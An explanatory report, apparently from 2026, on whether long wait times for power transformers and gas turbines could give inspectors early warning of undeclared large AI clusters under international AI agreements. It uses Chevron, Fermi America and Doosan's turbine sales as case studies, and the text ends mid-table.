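# Long equipment lead times as advance warning of large AI clusters

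## The equipment, the waits and how an order becomes a warning

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, networked to train or run AI models. The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, estimates that 100,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) draw about 130 megawatts. A site of that size needs a high-voltage grid connection, its own power plant, or both. The heaviest parts for either can have a lead time, measured from firm order to delivery, of two to five years, sometimes longer.

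Buyers have to order equipment so far ahead that someone watching the orders might learn of a planned cluster before anything is visible on the ground. Governments could use this warning if they ever agreed to limit or inspect large clusters, because they would then need to find sites that another party had not declared. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how long the equipment takes to arrive, how long the site takes to build, and how quickly the watcher can work out whom the equipment is for.

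### What the equipment does

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two coils of wire around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. Grids carry power over distance at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. A 130-megawatt site takes roughly 220 amperes in each conductor of a 345-kilovolt line. At 34.5 kilovolts it would take ten times as much, and the same wire would lose a hundred times as much heat. Large sites therefore connect at high voltage and use transformers to lower it on site.

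A large power transformer is a custom-built unit that changes voltage between the high-voltage grid and a large site. Each modern AI data center needs several, according to *The Data Center Development Gap* (Murphy and O'Neill, 2026), a review for the advisory firm Hilco Global. Distribution transformers, which are smaller and more standardised, lower the voltage again close to the user.

A generator step-up transformer does the opposite job, raising the voltage of a power plant's output to that of the grid. The US law firm Foley & Lardner counts these units among the largest and most specialised equipment in the power sector. Switchgear is the set of switches and breakers that routes power around a site and cuts off a faulty part before the fault can spread.

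Gas turbines, which burn gas to spin a generator, matter for AI clusters because developers increasingly plan on-site power plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Murphy and O'Neill estimate that a first utility connection in the United States takes five to seven years. Developers who build their own plants may have to wait for turbines instead, and they usually need step-up transformers too if the plant also feeds the grid.

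### Why the large units are slow to make

Manufacturers build most large power transformers to suit one buyer's voltages, site and grid. After engineers design the unit, workers stack the core from thin sheets of steel, wind the coils, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at voltages above its rating. If it fails a test, it can go back to the workshop. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, an article by Chopra and Boucher for the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, attributes part of the wait to these custom specifications, which only specialist manufacturers can meet.

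A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll so that it magnetises easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. Chopra and Boucher report that its price roughly doubled after January 2020, as major producers cut output and demand then recovered faster than they expected. Copper is a second constraint. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports that winding wire made to transformer specifications is in limited supply.

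There are also few factories. Chopra and Boucher estimate that US plants can meet only about a fifth of domestic transformer demand. A new plant can take decades to break even, and established manufacturers, with full schedules and higher margins, have had limited reason to risk money on one.

For turbines, the weak point is the hottest section, whose parts must keep their shape while spinning in burning gas. These parts need precision castings and heat-resistant coatings that few suppliers can produce. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, wrote in a March 2026 column that manufacturers need more castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers, and that bringing in new suppliers too fast could cause quality problems years later. A researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory described a similar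 problem with steam turbines, saying that US buyers cannot get small batches of castings and forgings above 100 or 200 pounds from domestic firms.

### Lead times since 2021

Most published averages for this equipment come from Wood Mackenzie. The firm counts lead times in weeks after receipt of order ("ARO"), as in its *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, so the figures include design time but not any negotiation before the order. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) gives the firm's average for gas turbines.

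The figure for early 2026 is much less reliable than the rest. Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* puts the lead time for step-up transformers above 160 weeks. Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn't Wait for the Approval* gives the same number for substation transformers, a different category. Both are secondary sources, and one has probably mislabelled the figure.

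| Equipment | Date | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 2021 | about 50 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| Power transformers | Q1 2022 | about 78 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformers | Q4 2023 | 127 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformers | 2024 | 120 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| Power transformers | Q1 2025 | 138 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformers | Q2 2025 | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
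| Step-up transformers | Q1 2025 | 148 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Step-up transformers | Q2 2025 | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Step-up transformers (category uncertain) | early 2026 | over 160 weeks | Energy News Beat |
| Switchgear | Q2 2025 | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Gas turbines, average | 2021 | about 2 years | The Vanguard USA |
| Gas turbines, average | 2025 | almost 5 years | The Vanguard USA |
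| Large gas turbines | March 2026 | over 5 years | Noble |
| Smaller gas turbines | March 2026 | 18 to 36 months | Noble |

The transformer rows do not form a consistent series. Wood Mackenzie groups its 2025 lead times by transformer type, not by voltage or size, so the same average can include both small and very large substation units. Chopra and Boucher give a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units in 2024, which is a better guide to what a single buyer might face.

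The 128-week figure is also old. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, from July 2026, still used it as the current US average, and so did Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, a month later. Other figures from 2026 mostly describe the top of the range. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie told Channel Dive that large power transformers take up to three years. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the biggest transformer maker, gave a figure of up to 40 months. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 36 to 48 months for some specialised units, compared with 7 to 14 months for large transformers before the pandemic. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) said high-capacity units take up to four years. For Europe, Daemers (2026), in *Europe's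 Power Grid Challenge*, gives the same four-year figure, citing the International Energy Agency. The Next Web reports three to five years for the largest transformers.

Quoted lead times for turbines also stretch to several years. Murphy and O'Neill give roughly six years, EPRI Journal's *Tackling Supply Chain Challenges with Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) gives five to seven, and the US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* gives up to seven.

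Some estimates are much lower. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest relays a report that the Chinese manufacturer JSHP Transformer has supplied 765-kilovolt units to the United States in one year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, some brokers deny that there is a real shortage and blame the way utilities buy. The brokers have an interest in saying this because they sell transformers, but the JSHP report suggests that a buyer who is free to choose any supplier may wait far less than the average. For a US project in 2026, 128 weeks is a fair central figure for a power transformer, and four years is plausible for an unusual one. A year may be possible for a buyer with access to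 a fast factory, which someone trying to hide a cluster would try hard to find.

### What an order could tell an inspector

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements already see suppliers as a source of information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that interviews with hardware vendors and cooling technicians, among others, could expose undeclared facilities. It adds that domestic interviews can help a government track AI supply chains and data-center construction. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use customs data to follow key components, and names contractors as possible whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation.

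*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks such evidence for one of its goals, establishing that no actor has hidden AI data centers. It treats whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as full layers of verification, though with "unclear effectiveness", and satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. A turbine maker's press release about an order would be a supplement, while a sales engineer's answers to an inspector would count as interview evidence.

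These proposals would work just as well if transformers took a month to arrive. The long lead time adds early warning. An inspector who learns of an order today also learns roughly when the site could begin to run, and may have years to ask about it. The early-warning claim holds only if the inspector learns of the order early and can attribute it, that is, link it to its final user, purpose and site.

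Before placing a firm order, a buyer often pays for a slot reservation, which holds a place in a factory's production schedule. The Next Web reports that some US utilities now pay for slots long before anyone has approved the project. It also reports that GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, expects to hold at least 110 gigawatts of orders and slot reservations by the end of 2026, a total that does not separate the two. An observer who learns of a reservation gets more warning than one who sees only the firm order, because by the time of the order the buyer has already served part of the wait.

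### Warning time and head start

Warning time runs from the moment an observer learns of an order and links it to an AI cluster to the moment the cluster starts operating. If the equipment is the last thing the cluster needs, the sum is:

**Warning time = lead time + installation time − delay in learning of the order and attributing it**

A long warning is of less value if a satellite would have shown the site anyway. The head start over imagery is the time by which knowledge of the order precedes construction that satellites can see:

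**Head start over imagery = warning time − construction time**

Construction time here means the time from ground-breaking to operation, and the builder schedules the work so that the buildings and the electrical equipment are ready together. If construction takes longer than the equipment's lead time, the order is placed after ground-breaking and the head start is negative.

Power transformers had an average lead time of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. If installation takes another 16 weeks, the cluster starts 144 weeks after the firm order. An observer who needs 12 weeks to learn of the order and attribute it would then have 132 weeks of warning. But if construction takes 104 weeks, the builder breaks ground in week 40, so the order gives the observer only 28 weeks more warning than satellite images would.

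If the lead time falls to 60 weeks and everything else stays the same, the cluster starts 76 weeks after the order, so the builder has to break ground 28 weeks before placing it. The observer still learns of the order in week 12, when construction has been under way for 40 weeks. That leaves 64 weeks of warning, but imagery could have given more.

On these assumptions, tracking orders gives warning at the same time as satellite imagery when the lead time is 100 weeks. Power transformers had a lead time of 50 weeks in 2021, which would have left an observer tracking orders 50 weeks behind imagery. In early 2022 the lead time was 78 weeks, and the observer would have been 22 weeks behind. By the end of 2023 the average had reached 127 weeks, which would have put the observer 27 weeks ahead. Transformer orders therefore give earlier warning than satellites only because waits have grown recently,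 and the advantage would disappear if the average fell by 27 weeks. Switchgear, at 44 weeks, would leave the observer 56 weeks behind.

### How long construction takes

The assumed 104 weeks for construction matches Global Data Center Hub's figure of roughly two years for a data-center building. Murphy and O'Neill give 18 to 36 months from ground-breaking to readiness for operation for a standard hyperscale data center (the type that the largest cloud companies build) and 36 to 60 months for an AI mega-campus. The table below shows the head start in weeks across those ranges, with installation still at 16 weeks and the delay at 12.

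| Lead time | Construction 78 weeks (18 months) | 104 weeks | 156 weeks (36 months) | 260 weeks (60 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 weeks | −14 | −40 | −92 | −196 |
| 104 weeks | 30 | 4 | −48 | −152 |
| 128 weeks (power transformers, Q2 2025) | 54 | 28 | −24 | −128 |
| 143 weeks (step-up transformers, Q2 2025) | 69 | 43 | −9 | −113 |
| 260 weeks (large turbines, about five years) | 186 | 160 | 108 | 4 |

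Equipment orders probably give more warning than a build time of three to five years for AI campuses would suggest. With build times that long, an average transformer order would give no head start over satellite images, and only orders for large turbines would. But a campus can open one hall at a time, and the date that matters to an inspector is when the first large group of chips starts to run, which may be long before the last building is finished. The published durations also describe what is typical and don't give start and finish dates for individual AI clusters, so they can't settle whether 104 weeks is right. At least one builder, xAI, finished its Colossus cluster much faster by using equipment that was already available.

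The 16 weeks for installation is also an assumption, and it is probably too short for a gas-fired power plant, where crews must assemble and test the turbines, generators and fuel supply after delivery. A longer installation would lengthen the warning. The calculations also assume that analysts can recognize the cluster in imagery as soon as ground is broken. But a cleared field might look like the start of a warehouse, and each week analysts need to tell the difference adds a week to the head start.

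### The delay

The 12-week delay is the most doubtful of the assumptions. In the main example, a 40-week delay would use up the entire head start, and many things can delay an observer that long. Noble explains that EPRI does not estimate a US turbine shortfall because it is not always clear whether an order is for a data center, a utility's new capacity or a contingency. EPRI studies this market professionally, and an inspector would have the same difficulty.

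Noble counts 846 gas turbines ordered worldwide in 2025. The most advanced large models made up 14%, or about 120 machines, few enough for a small team to look into one at a time. That would be harder for turbines under 100 megawatts, which made up 70% of the units and have shorter lead times. Channel Dive, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports that data centers took under 2% of the US electrical equipment market six years ago and could take up to 40% by 2030. At that share, someone who guessed that a given order was for a data center would often be right, but still wouldn't know which data center it was for or whether AI chips would fill it.

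The source of the information matters as much as the analyst's skill. Murphy and O'Neill put imports at 80% of US power transformers, so customs records would cover most of the large units. But a customs record appears only when the transformer crosses the border, close to the end of the lead time. An observer who relies on it has a delay of about 128 weeks instead of 12. By then, 88 weeks have passed since the builder broke ground, and only the 16 weeks of installation remain as warning. To gain the years of warning that the queue seems to offer, the observer needs to learn of the order itself from the manufacturer, the buyer or someone who works for one of them.

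## Turbines bought before there was a customer: Chevron and Fermi America

Chevron, the US oil company, and Fermi America, a Texas developer founded in early 2025, publicly announced their gas turbines while looking for customers. Observers only had to work out who would use the power, but this was difficult because the companies had bought or reserved the turbines before they had a customer.

### Chevron's seven turbines

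On 28 January 2025, Chevron (2025) and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced a plan to build gas-fired power plants for US data centers. They had reserved slots for seven of GE Vernova's large 7HA turbines, planned to build up to 4 gigawatts of capacity, and wanted the first plant running by the end of 2027. They named three regions (the Southeast, Midwest and West) but no site or customer. Three days later, Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, told financial analysts that the company was still choosing sites and talking to potential customers, the petroleum journal JPT reported.

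The partners did not publish the date they reserved the slots, so the public record shows only that they held them by 28 January. JPT reported that the first deliveries were due in late 2026, less than two years away, while the average wait for a gas turbine was nearing five years. Either the partners had made the reservation well before the announcement, or they had obtained unusually early slots. If they had reserved well before the announcement, someone at GE Vernova could have known of the purchase long before the public did.

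It is also unclear when the reservation became a firm order. S&P Global (2025) described the turbines as on order in March 2025, but a trade journalist might use that phrase for a reservation too. In a Texas tax application that autumn, Chevron said it had ordered them. Chevron probably made the commitment in 2025, and an outside observer had no way to see it happen.

That March, Wirth told an energy conference that Chevron would look for a site with access to gas, places to store captured carbon, and renewable or geothermal power. S&P Global noted that developers of data-center power plants were especially interested in the Permian Basin of West Texas, where a shortage of pipelines had pushed local gas prices below zero in 2024. A good analyst might have guessed the Permian from this, although Texas fits the three regions in the January announcement only if they are read loosely.

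The site became public in October 2025. Energy Forge One LLC applied for an air permit on 17 October, and a week later the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, issued a *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit (NORI)*. The notice gives driving directions and map coordinates for a power plant near Pecos, in Reeves County, but does not mention Chevron or a data center.

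An observer could also have estimated the plant's size. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists proposed emissions of about 11.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. New gas plants emit roughly 0.4 to 0.55 tons per megawatt-hour, depending mainly on whether they use their exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. If the plant ran all year, those emissions would imply about 2.4 to 3.3 gigawatts, a range that includes the figure Chevron announced eight months later.

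An observer could have linked Energy Forge One to Chevron within a few more weeks at most. Texas Standard's *Developer calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the 'largest power project'* dates Chevron's announcement to November 2025. The Texas Comptroller's *Application Details* shows that the state posted Energy Forge One's application for a tax break on 10 November and added supplements through December. *Chevron to Fuel Massive Microsoft West Texas Data Center With Natural Gas* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Chevron stated in the application that five of the seven turbines would go to West Texas. By the end of 2025, an observer could have known the buyer, the site, the approximate size and the number of turbines, but still not the user.

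Reports of exclusive talks with Microsoft came out before the contract was announced. *In Reeves County, The Poorest Kids Pay For Microsoft's AI*, from the opinion newsletter Lone Star Left, dates the exclusivity agreement to March 2026, though such a newsletter is a weak source for a date. On 22 June, Chevron (2026) announced that its wholly owned subsidiary Energy Forge One had signed a 20-year agreement to power a Microsoft data center next to the plant, Project Kilby. The plant would have a capacity of about 2.67 gigawatts and deliver first power in 2028.

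Chevron thus has a customer for about two-thirds of the capacity it first announced, at one site instead of several, and up to a year later than planned. The GE Vernova turbines will supply most of the power. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, will provide the rest, according to De Lombaerde's *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft*. If five of the seven GE Vernova turbines go to Kilby, two have no publicly known destination. At S&P Global's figure of 550 megawatts each, those two could power another gigawatt-scale site. Chevron's head of new energies has said his team is exploring more such projects with Microsoft and other companies.

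Chemical Processing's *Chevron Plans 2.67-GW West Texas Power Facility for Microsoft Data Center* reports Microsoft's statement that the campus will add about 2 gigawatts of data-center capacity for AI and cloud computing. Even with the signed contract, an inspector would need to find out how much of that capacity will go to AI chips and whether Microsoft will network them into one cluster.

### How much warning Chevron's purchase gave

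First power in 2028 could come in any month. The table uses 1 July, so the warning times could be off by about 26 weeks either way. It also counts first power as the start of the cluster, although Microsoft may need longer to get the chips running.

The table's head start over imagery is based on the assumption that construction begins in January 2027, just after Chevron's planned deadline for its final investment decision. That would leave 78 weeks for construction, the shortest time Murphy and O'Neill give for a standard hyperscale data center.

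| What became public | Date | Warning time (weeks) | Head start over imagery (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turbines for US data centers | 28 January 2025 | 179 | 101 |
| The site near Pecos | 24 October 2025 | 140 | 62 |
| The contract with Microsoft | 22 June 2026 | 106 | 28 |

For the warning formula, the time from the January announcement to first power is 179 weeks, and 73 of those weeks passed before Chevron confirmed the user. An observer who acted on the reports of exclusive talks might have gained about 12 weeks of warning.

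The head start over satellites depends only partly on the assumed construction date. McLaughlin reported on the day of the signing that construction had not begun. Even if crews had broken ground the next morning, the turbine announcement would have come 73 weeks earlier and the permit notice, which was free and public, 34 weeks earlier.

The formula would have done worse at predicting the start date. With deliveries from late 2026 and 16 weeks of installation, an observer would have expected power in spring 2027. Chevron's own target implied about a year between delivery and operation. Unless GE Vernova has since postponed the deliveries, even allowing a year gives too early a date, and waiting for a customer, permits and an investment decision has probably delayed the project more than the turbines have.

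TCEQ's *Energy Forge One LLC* (2026), a notice of a public meeting on 10 June 2026, shows that the air permit was still an application twelve days before Microsoft signed. Infrasure's *Kilby1 Part 6 Large Block Combined Cycle (ERCOT-29INR0199)* lists a 1,056-megawatt block of Kilby that joined the Texas grid operator's queue of proposed power plants in February 2026, with operation proposed for July 2029. That date is consistent with first power in 2028, because Chevron plans to build in phases, but it suggests that a large part of the plant may start a year or more after the first phase.

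### Fermi America's turbines

Fermi America made its location public from the start. The company announced Project Matador in June 2025, on about 7,570 acres near Amarillo that it leases from the Texas Tech University System. *Fermi America (Project Matador)*, a profile by the project-tracking firm Cleanview, records a planned capacity of 11 gigawatts, which Fermi later raised to 17. The company told investors it expected to generate 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. In August 2025 it applied for air permits for 6 gigawatts of gas power, according to Texas Standard.

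Fermi assembled its equipment from several sources, some of them much faster than the normal queue.

| Equipment | Output | How Fermi obtained it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven GE TM2500 mobile turbines | 157.5 MW | Long-term lease | Delivery promised for late 2025 |
| Three GE Frame 6B turbines and a steam turbine | Over 200 MW | Refurbished machines | No delivery date published |
| Six Siemens SGT-800 turbines and a steam turbine | 478 MW | Through Firebird LNG | Gas turbines reached Houston by February 2026 |
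| Six more SGT-800 turbines | 342 MW | Order with Siemens Energy | Delivery in pairs during 2028 |
| Three Siemens SGT6-5000F turbines | Up to 1.1 GW | Letter of intent at first | Early engineering agreed in June 2026 |

The refurbished GE turbines already existed, and the mobile units almost certainly did too. Tracey (2025) reported the lease of the mobile units on 3 November, with delivery in the same quarter, which left at most eight weeks.

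The first six SGT-800s are harder to classify. Fermi America (2026) announced on 9 February that they had reached the Port of Houston. The company was then about a year old, and Noble gives lead times of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, so Fermi could hardly have ordered them new and received them in that time. For comparison, on 27 March Fermi America (2026) gave delivery dates throughout 2028 for six more SGT-800s, which it had already ordered and was paying for in instalments.

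Fermi therefore probably took over either finished Siemens turbines or a well-advanced order for them. Cleanview's phrase "via Firebird LNG" is consistent with both possibilities. Either way, the original order would have misled an observer at the factory, because the buyer would have appeared to be a company with LNG (liquefied natural gas) in its name, not a data-center developer near Amarillo.

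Political help may also have shortened Fermi's wait. Cleanview reports that Toby Neugebauer, then Fermi's chief executive, told investors on the company's first earnings call that two US cabinet members had stepped in during trade talks with Germany to help Fermi secure Siemens turbines. He had an interest in making the company look well connected. If he was right, a published average lead time would be a poor guide to how long a government-backed project has to wait.

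### Fermi's search for a customer

In September 2025 Fermi signed a letter of intent with an unnamed tenant. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе*, describes the letter as non-binding and the tenant as having an investment-grade credit rating. Fermi went public in October and began clearing land the same month. In November it announced that the tenant had agreed to provide $150 million towards the project.

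Neugebauer told Business Insider that the tenant was Amazon, but Fermi then denied it. The tenant's exclusive negotiating period ended on 9 December, and two days later the tenant terminated the funding agreement. Fermi had not drawn any of the money.

The first six SGT-800s arrived two months after the tenant left. That same month, the state regulator approved an air permit for 90 Siemens turbines, as Hester (2026) wrote for the American College of Environmental Lawyers. In March, Fermi America (2026) claimed to have secured over 2 gigawatts of generating equipment. On 30 March, its finance chief told investors that the company would not spend heavily on construction without a tenant, and that it might have to give up turbines it had pledged as collateral. Both he and Neugebauer left in April.

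In spring 2026, the turbine orders suggested that a 2-gigawatt project was moving ahead, but satellite images showed that it had stalled. Cleanview found no data-center buildings at the site in April, six months after clearing began, and little change since February. At the same stage, the developer Crusoe had finished the shell of its first building at Abilene, another Texas AI campus.

Work resumed slowly. On 30 June, Fermi America's *Fermi Selects Primoris Services Corporation to Engineer and Construct Balance of Plant* (2026) reported that the company's contractor had dug the foundation pits for the first six SGT-800s. Fermi America and the contractor had not yet signed a final construction contract, almost five months after the turbines landed. Also in June, Fermi America's *Fermi Inc. Selects TSK, Spain's Largest EPC Firm* (2026) announced early engineering for the three larger Siemens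 turbines.

In August, Fermi signed a lease with TensorWave, a cloud company backed by the chip maker AMD. ServerNews reports that the lease covers 650 megawatts in total, with a first phase of 222 megawatts due in the second half of 2027. The same month, Fermi reached a framework agreement with Hillcore for a power complex of about 2.6 gigawatts (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*).

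The TensorWave lease lasted about three months. On 12 November, Fermi America announced in *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) that the lease had ended and that it had a new customer for 600 megawatts. The customer agreed to prepay $200 million and put $15 million towards early construction, but it had not signed a lease. Ashraf, in *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*, cites a Financial Times report that the customer is Amazon, which would build its own data centers there. Fermi planned to mobilise on site by 1 December and deliver first power around mid-2027.

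The table sets out what an observer could have concluded as each purchase or agreement became public. The location, near Amarillo, was known throughout.

| Date | New evidence of capacity | Likely user | Likelihood of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Permit application for 6 GW | Unknown | Low: a permit application commits the company to little |
| November 2025 | 157.5 MW leased | Unnamed tenant, reportedly Amazon | Higher, if the tenant pays |
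| February 2026 | First six SGT-800s in the United States | None | Power plant more likely, data center less so |
| March 2026 | Six more SGT-800s due in 2028 | None | Falling: the turbines may go to lenders |
| June 2026 | Engineering for up to 1.1 GW | None | Slightly higher, as site work resumes |
| August 2026 | Framework for about 2.6 GW | TensorWave | Higher, until the lease ends |
| November 2026 | No new turbines | Unnamed, reportedly Amazon | Highest so far for 600 MW, but still no lease |

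### How much warning Fermi's purchases gave

Assuming a start date of 1 July 2027, the project's announcement in June 2025 gave at least 104 weeks of warning, the arrival of the SGT-800s gave 72, and the agreement with the new customer gave only 33. If the Financial Times is wrong about Amazon, or if this customer also leaves, even the 33-week warning would be about the wrong user.

The formula's date would have been far off. Adding 16 weeks of installation to the February arrival gives a start around 1 June 2026. Fermi's target is now 13 months later than that, and it is for power only. At Abilene, according to Cleanview, Crusoe took 13 months from the start of vertical construction to operation, with crews working around the clock. A builder who matched that pace from December 2026 would finish in January 2028, so Matador could have power for months before any chips use it.

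The length of the advance warning depends on what counts as construction. Fermi announced the project three to five months before it cleared the land, but it announced the lease of the mobile turbines after clearing had begun, so the lease gave no advance warning of that step. Cleared land, however, was a poor sign of a data center. If the first useful image shows a building going up, and work on the buildings starts in December 2026 at the earliest, the June 2025 announcement came at least about 74 weeks ahead.

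### What a speculative purchase does to the warning

A developer that orders before it has a customer starts the equipment's lead time earlier, so the capacity becomes visible earlier. Chevron's announcement came 73 weeks before its contract with Microsoft. Such purchases would be very useful to an inspector estimating how much AI power could appear in a country within three years.

For a particular cluster, however, buying turbines speculatively shortens the warning, because the eventual user skips most of the wait. If Microsoft had signed in June 2026 and Chevron had ordered the turbines only then, the plant could not have started before mid-2031, because large turbines take over five years to arrive. The contract would then have given about 260 weeks of warning instead of 106. At Matador, the new customer could have power 33 weeks after the deal became public because Fermi already has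 the turbines.

An inspector looking for hidden clusters who watched only the companies that run AI clusters would have missed both gas turbine purchases, because neither Microsoft nor Fermi's customer had to order the turbines itself. An actor who wanted to avoid attention could look for a developer with turbines and no tenant. The inspector would need a list of such developers and a way to learn quickly when one finds a customer or sells its equipment.

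Such a list would contain many false leads. A developer can move its turbines to another site, sell them to a utility or hand them to a lender. Several developers may also be pursuing the same customer and together order turbines for more clusters than will be built. Ashraf reports that Fermi's talks with Amazon and Oracle collapsed. Either company could have gone to a rival developer.

The wider Texas market looks similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft and Chevron sign 20-year power deal for Texas data center* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, counted 33 gigawatts of planned data-center power projects in the state, most at an early stage. An analyst at Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, told Texas Standard that developers were building to meet speculative AI demand.

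Chevron's seven turbines and the 2.2 gigawatts that Fermi now claims total about 6 gigawatts. Customers have signed up for at most 3.3 gigawatts of that, and neither company had powered a data center by November 2026. An inspector who treated every announced gigawatt as a future cluster would have been badly wrong about both projects. However, two projects are too few to give a general success rate, and companies that publicise their turbines may be less likely to finish than those that stay quiet.

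### What the payments add

An order is better evidence than an announcement because it costs money. Fermi has talked of 17 gigawatts and has a permit for about 6, but it claims equipment for only 2.2, and its one current customer has committed to 0.6. An estimate based on equipment would have been almost nine-tenths lower than one based on the 17 gigawatts. The permit for 90 Siemens turbines is a similar overstatement, since Fermi had bought or reserved 15.

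After the deposit, manufacturers collect progress payments as they build the machine, so an order becomes more credible as it advances. The amount Fermi borrowed suggests that its orders were not just for publicity. In February 2026 it arranged equipment loans of $500 million and about $200 million. In March it borrowed another $165 million to cover all the remaining payments on its six later SGT-800s, about $27.5 million per turbine. Its debt rose from $110 million at the end of 2025 to $958 million by the end of September 2026.

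Chevron's commitment is also large. The Texas Comptroller lists the Energy Forge One project at $6.5 billion, although most of that was still unspent when Microsoft signed, because Chevron had not yet made its final investment decision. Energy Forge had told the state that costs would rule out the West Texas site without a tax break. Companies applying for a tax break have an incentive to say this, but the turbine order did not tie Chevron to Pecos, because it could have used the turbines elsewhere.

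How firmly a turbine order commits the buyer depends on how much it would lose by backing out, which can be far less than the price of the equipment. While turbines are scarce, a developer may be able to resell a production slot or a finished machine for close to what it paid, perhaps more. Fermi's lenders accepted turbines as security, presumably because they thought they could sell them. If demand collapsed, as it did after the US gas turbine boom of 1999 to 2003, buyers would lose much more by abandoning an order, but many would no longer want the power. A large payment to a turbine maker is therefore good evidence that someone will use the machine, but only moderate evidence of where.

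A customer's payment is stronger evidence about the site, because the customer cannot so easily resell its share of someone else's power plant. The tenant behind the $150 million that Fermi announced in November 2025 left before paying any of it. A year later Fermi confirmed that it had received funding under the $200 million prepayment agreement, according to Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Jumps After Fermi Secures $200M Prepayment With ‘Unnamed Hyperscaler’*. That funding makes the 600 megawatts much more believable than anything Fermi had announced before, though the company still had to meet conditions in its own land lease before anyone could put up a building.

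## Orders that did not name the user: xAI's Korean turbines and Entergy's plants for Meta

Chevron and Fermi America publicised their turbines and then looked for customers. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Facebook's owner, Meta, were the intended users from the start, but their names were missing from the first public reports, so observers had to work out who each order was for. xAI bought from a Korean manufacturer that announced the sale but not the buyer. Meta relied on a utility, Entergy Louisiana, which ordered the equipment and called Meta's subsidiary "the Customer" in its filings.

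### Doosan's American orders

On 13 October 2025 the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility announced that it would supply two 380-megawatt gas turbines to a large US technology company by the end of 2026. They were the first gas turbines it had sold abroad, according to Lokmat Times' *Doosan Enerbility makes U.S. gas turbine debut* (2025). On 17 December it announced that the same company had ordered three more for data centers it was building. One would be delivered in 2027 and the other two in 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines*. By then an observer knew that a single technology company had ordered 1.9 gigawatts of turbines in about two months, an amount few companies could have needed.

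On 5 January 2026, Musk confirmed that xAI was the buyer by replying "True" to an X post from SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, The Asia Business Daily's *Musk Personally Confirms* reports. This is stronger evidence than most one-word replies on social media because Musk founded xAI and the post's details (five turbines, two of them due by the end of 2026) match Doosan's announcements. He did not name a site, so the turbines could have been for a data center xAI was already running or for a new one.

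On 6 March 2026, Doosan announced its largest American order, for seven more 380-megawatt turbines with generators, to be delivered one a month from May 2029. The Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US* describes the buyer only as an American company building a data center.

Nobody has confirmed that this buyer is xAI. xAI is a natural guess because it placed both earlier US orders, but Doosan emphasized in December that the customer was a repeat buyer and did not do so in March. Cook (2026), in *Doosan Enerbility Secures Another Large-Scale Turbine Order with U.S. Client*, writes that Doosan's 12 American turbines will go to "various clients", which suggests at least one other buyer, although a trade journalist might use the phrase loosely. The buyer is best treated as unknown, with xAI as one candidate.

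### What Korean rules made public

The Asia Business Daily explains that Doosan had to disclose the December order publicly because it was worth more than 2.5% of the company's recent annual revenue of 16.233 trillion won. That threshold is about 406 billion won, so the three turbines cost an average of at least 135 billion won each. Doosan evidently did not have to name the buyer, since the name was still news in January.

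Such a rule is useful because it applies whether or not the buyer wants publicity, but it misses smaller orders. Two turbines, at 135 billion won each, would cost about 271 billion won and fall below the threshold. Doosan may have announced the October order simply because it was proud of its first export. A buyer who wanted to avoid disclosure could try splitting a purchase into several small orders, or could buy from a manufacturer with much higher revenue, for which the same order would be a smaller percentage.

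People at Doosan know more than the company's disclosure contains. Its Houston subsidiary will maintain the turbines in the United States, so staff there will have to know where the turbines are. An inspector with the right to question Doosan's employees could learn the buyer and the site.

### From 14 months to 38

| Announced | Turbines | Delivery | Time from announcement | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
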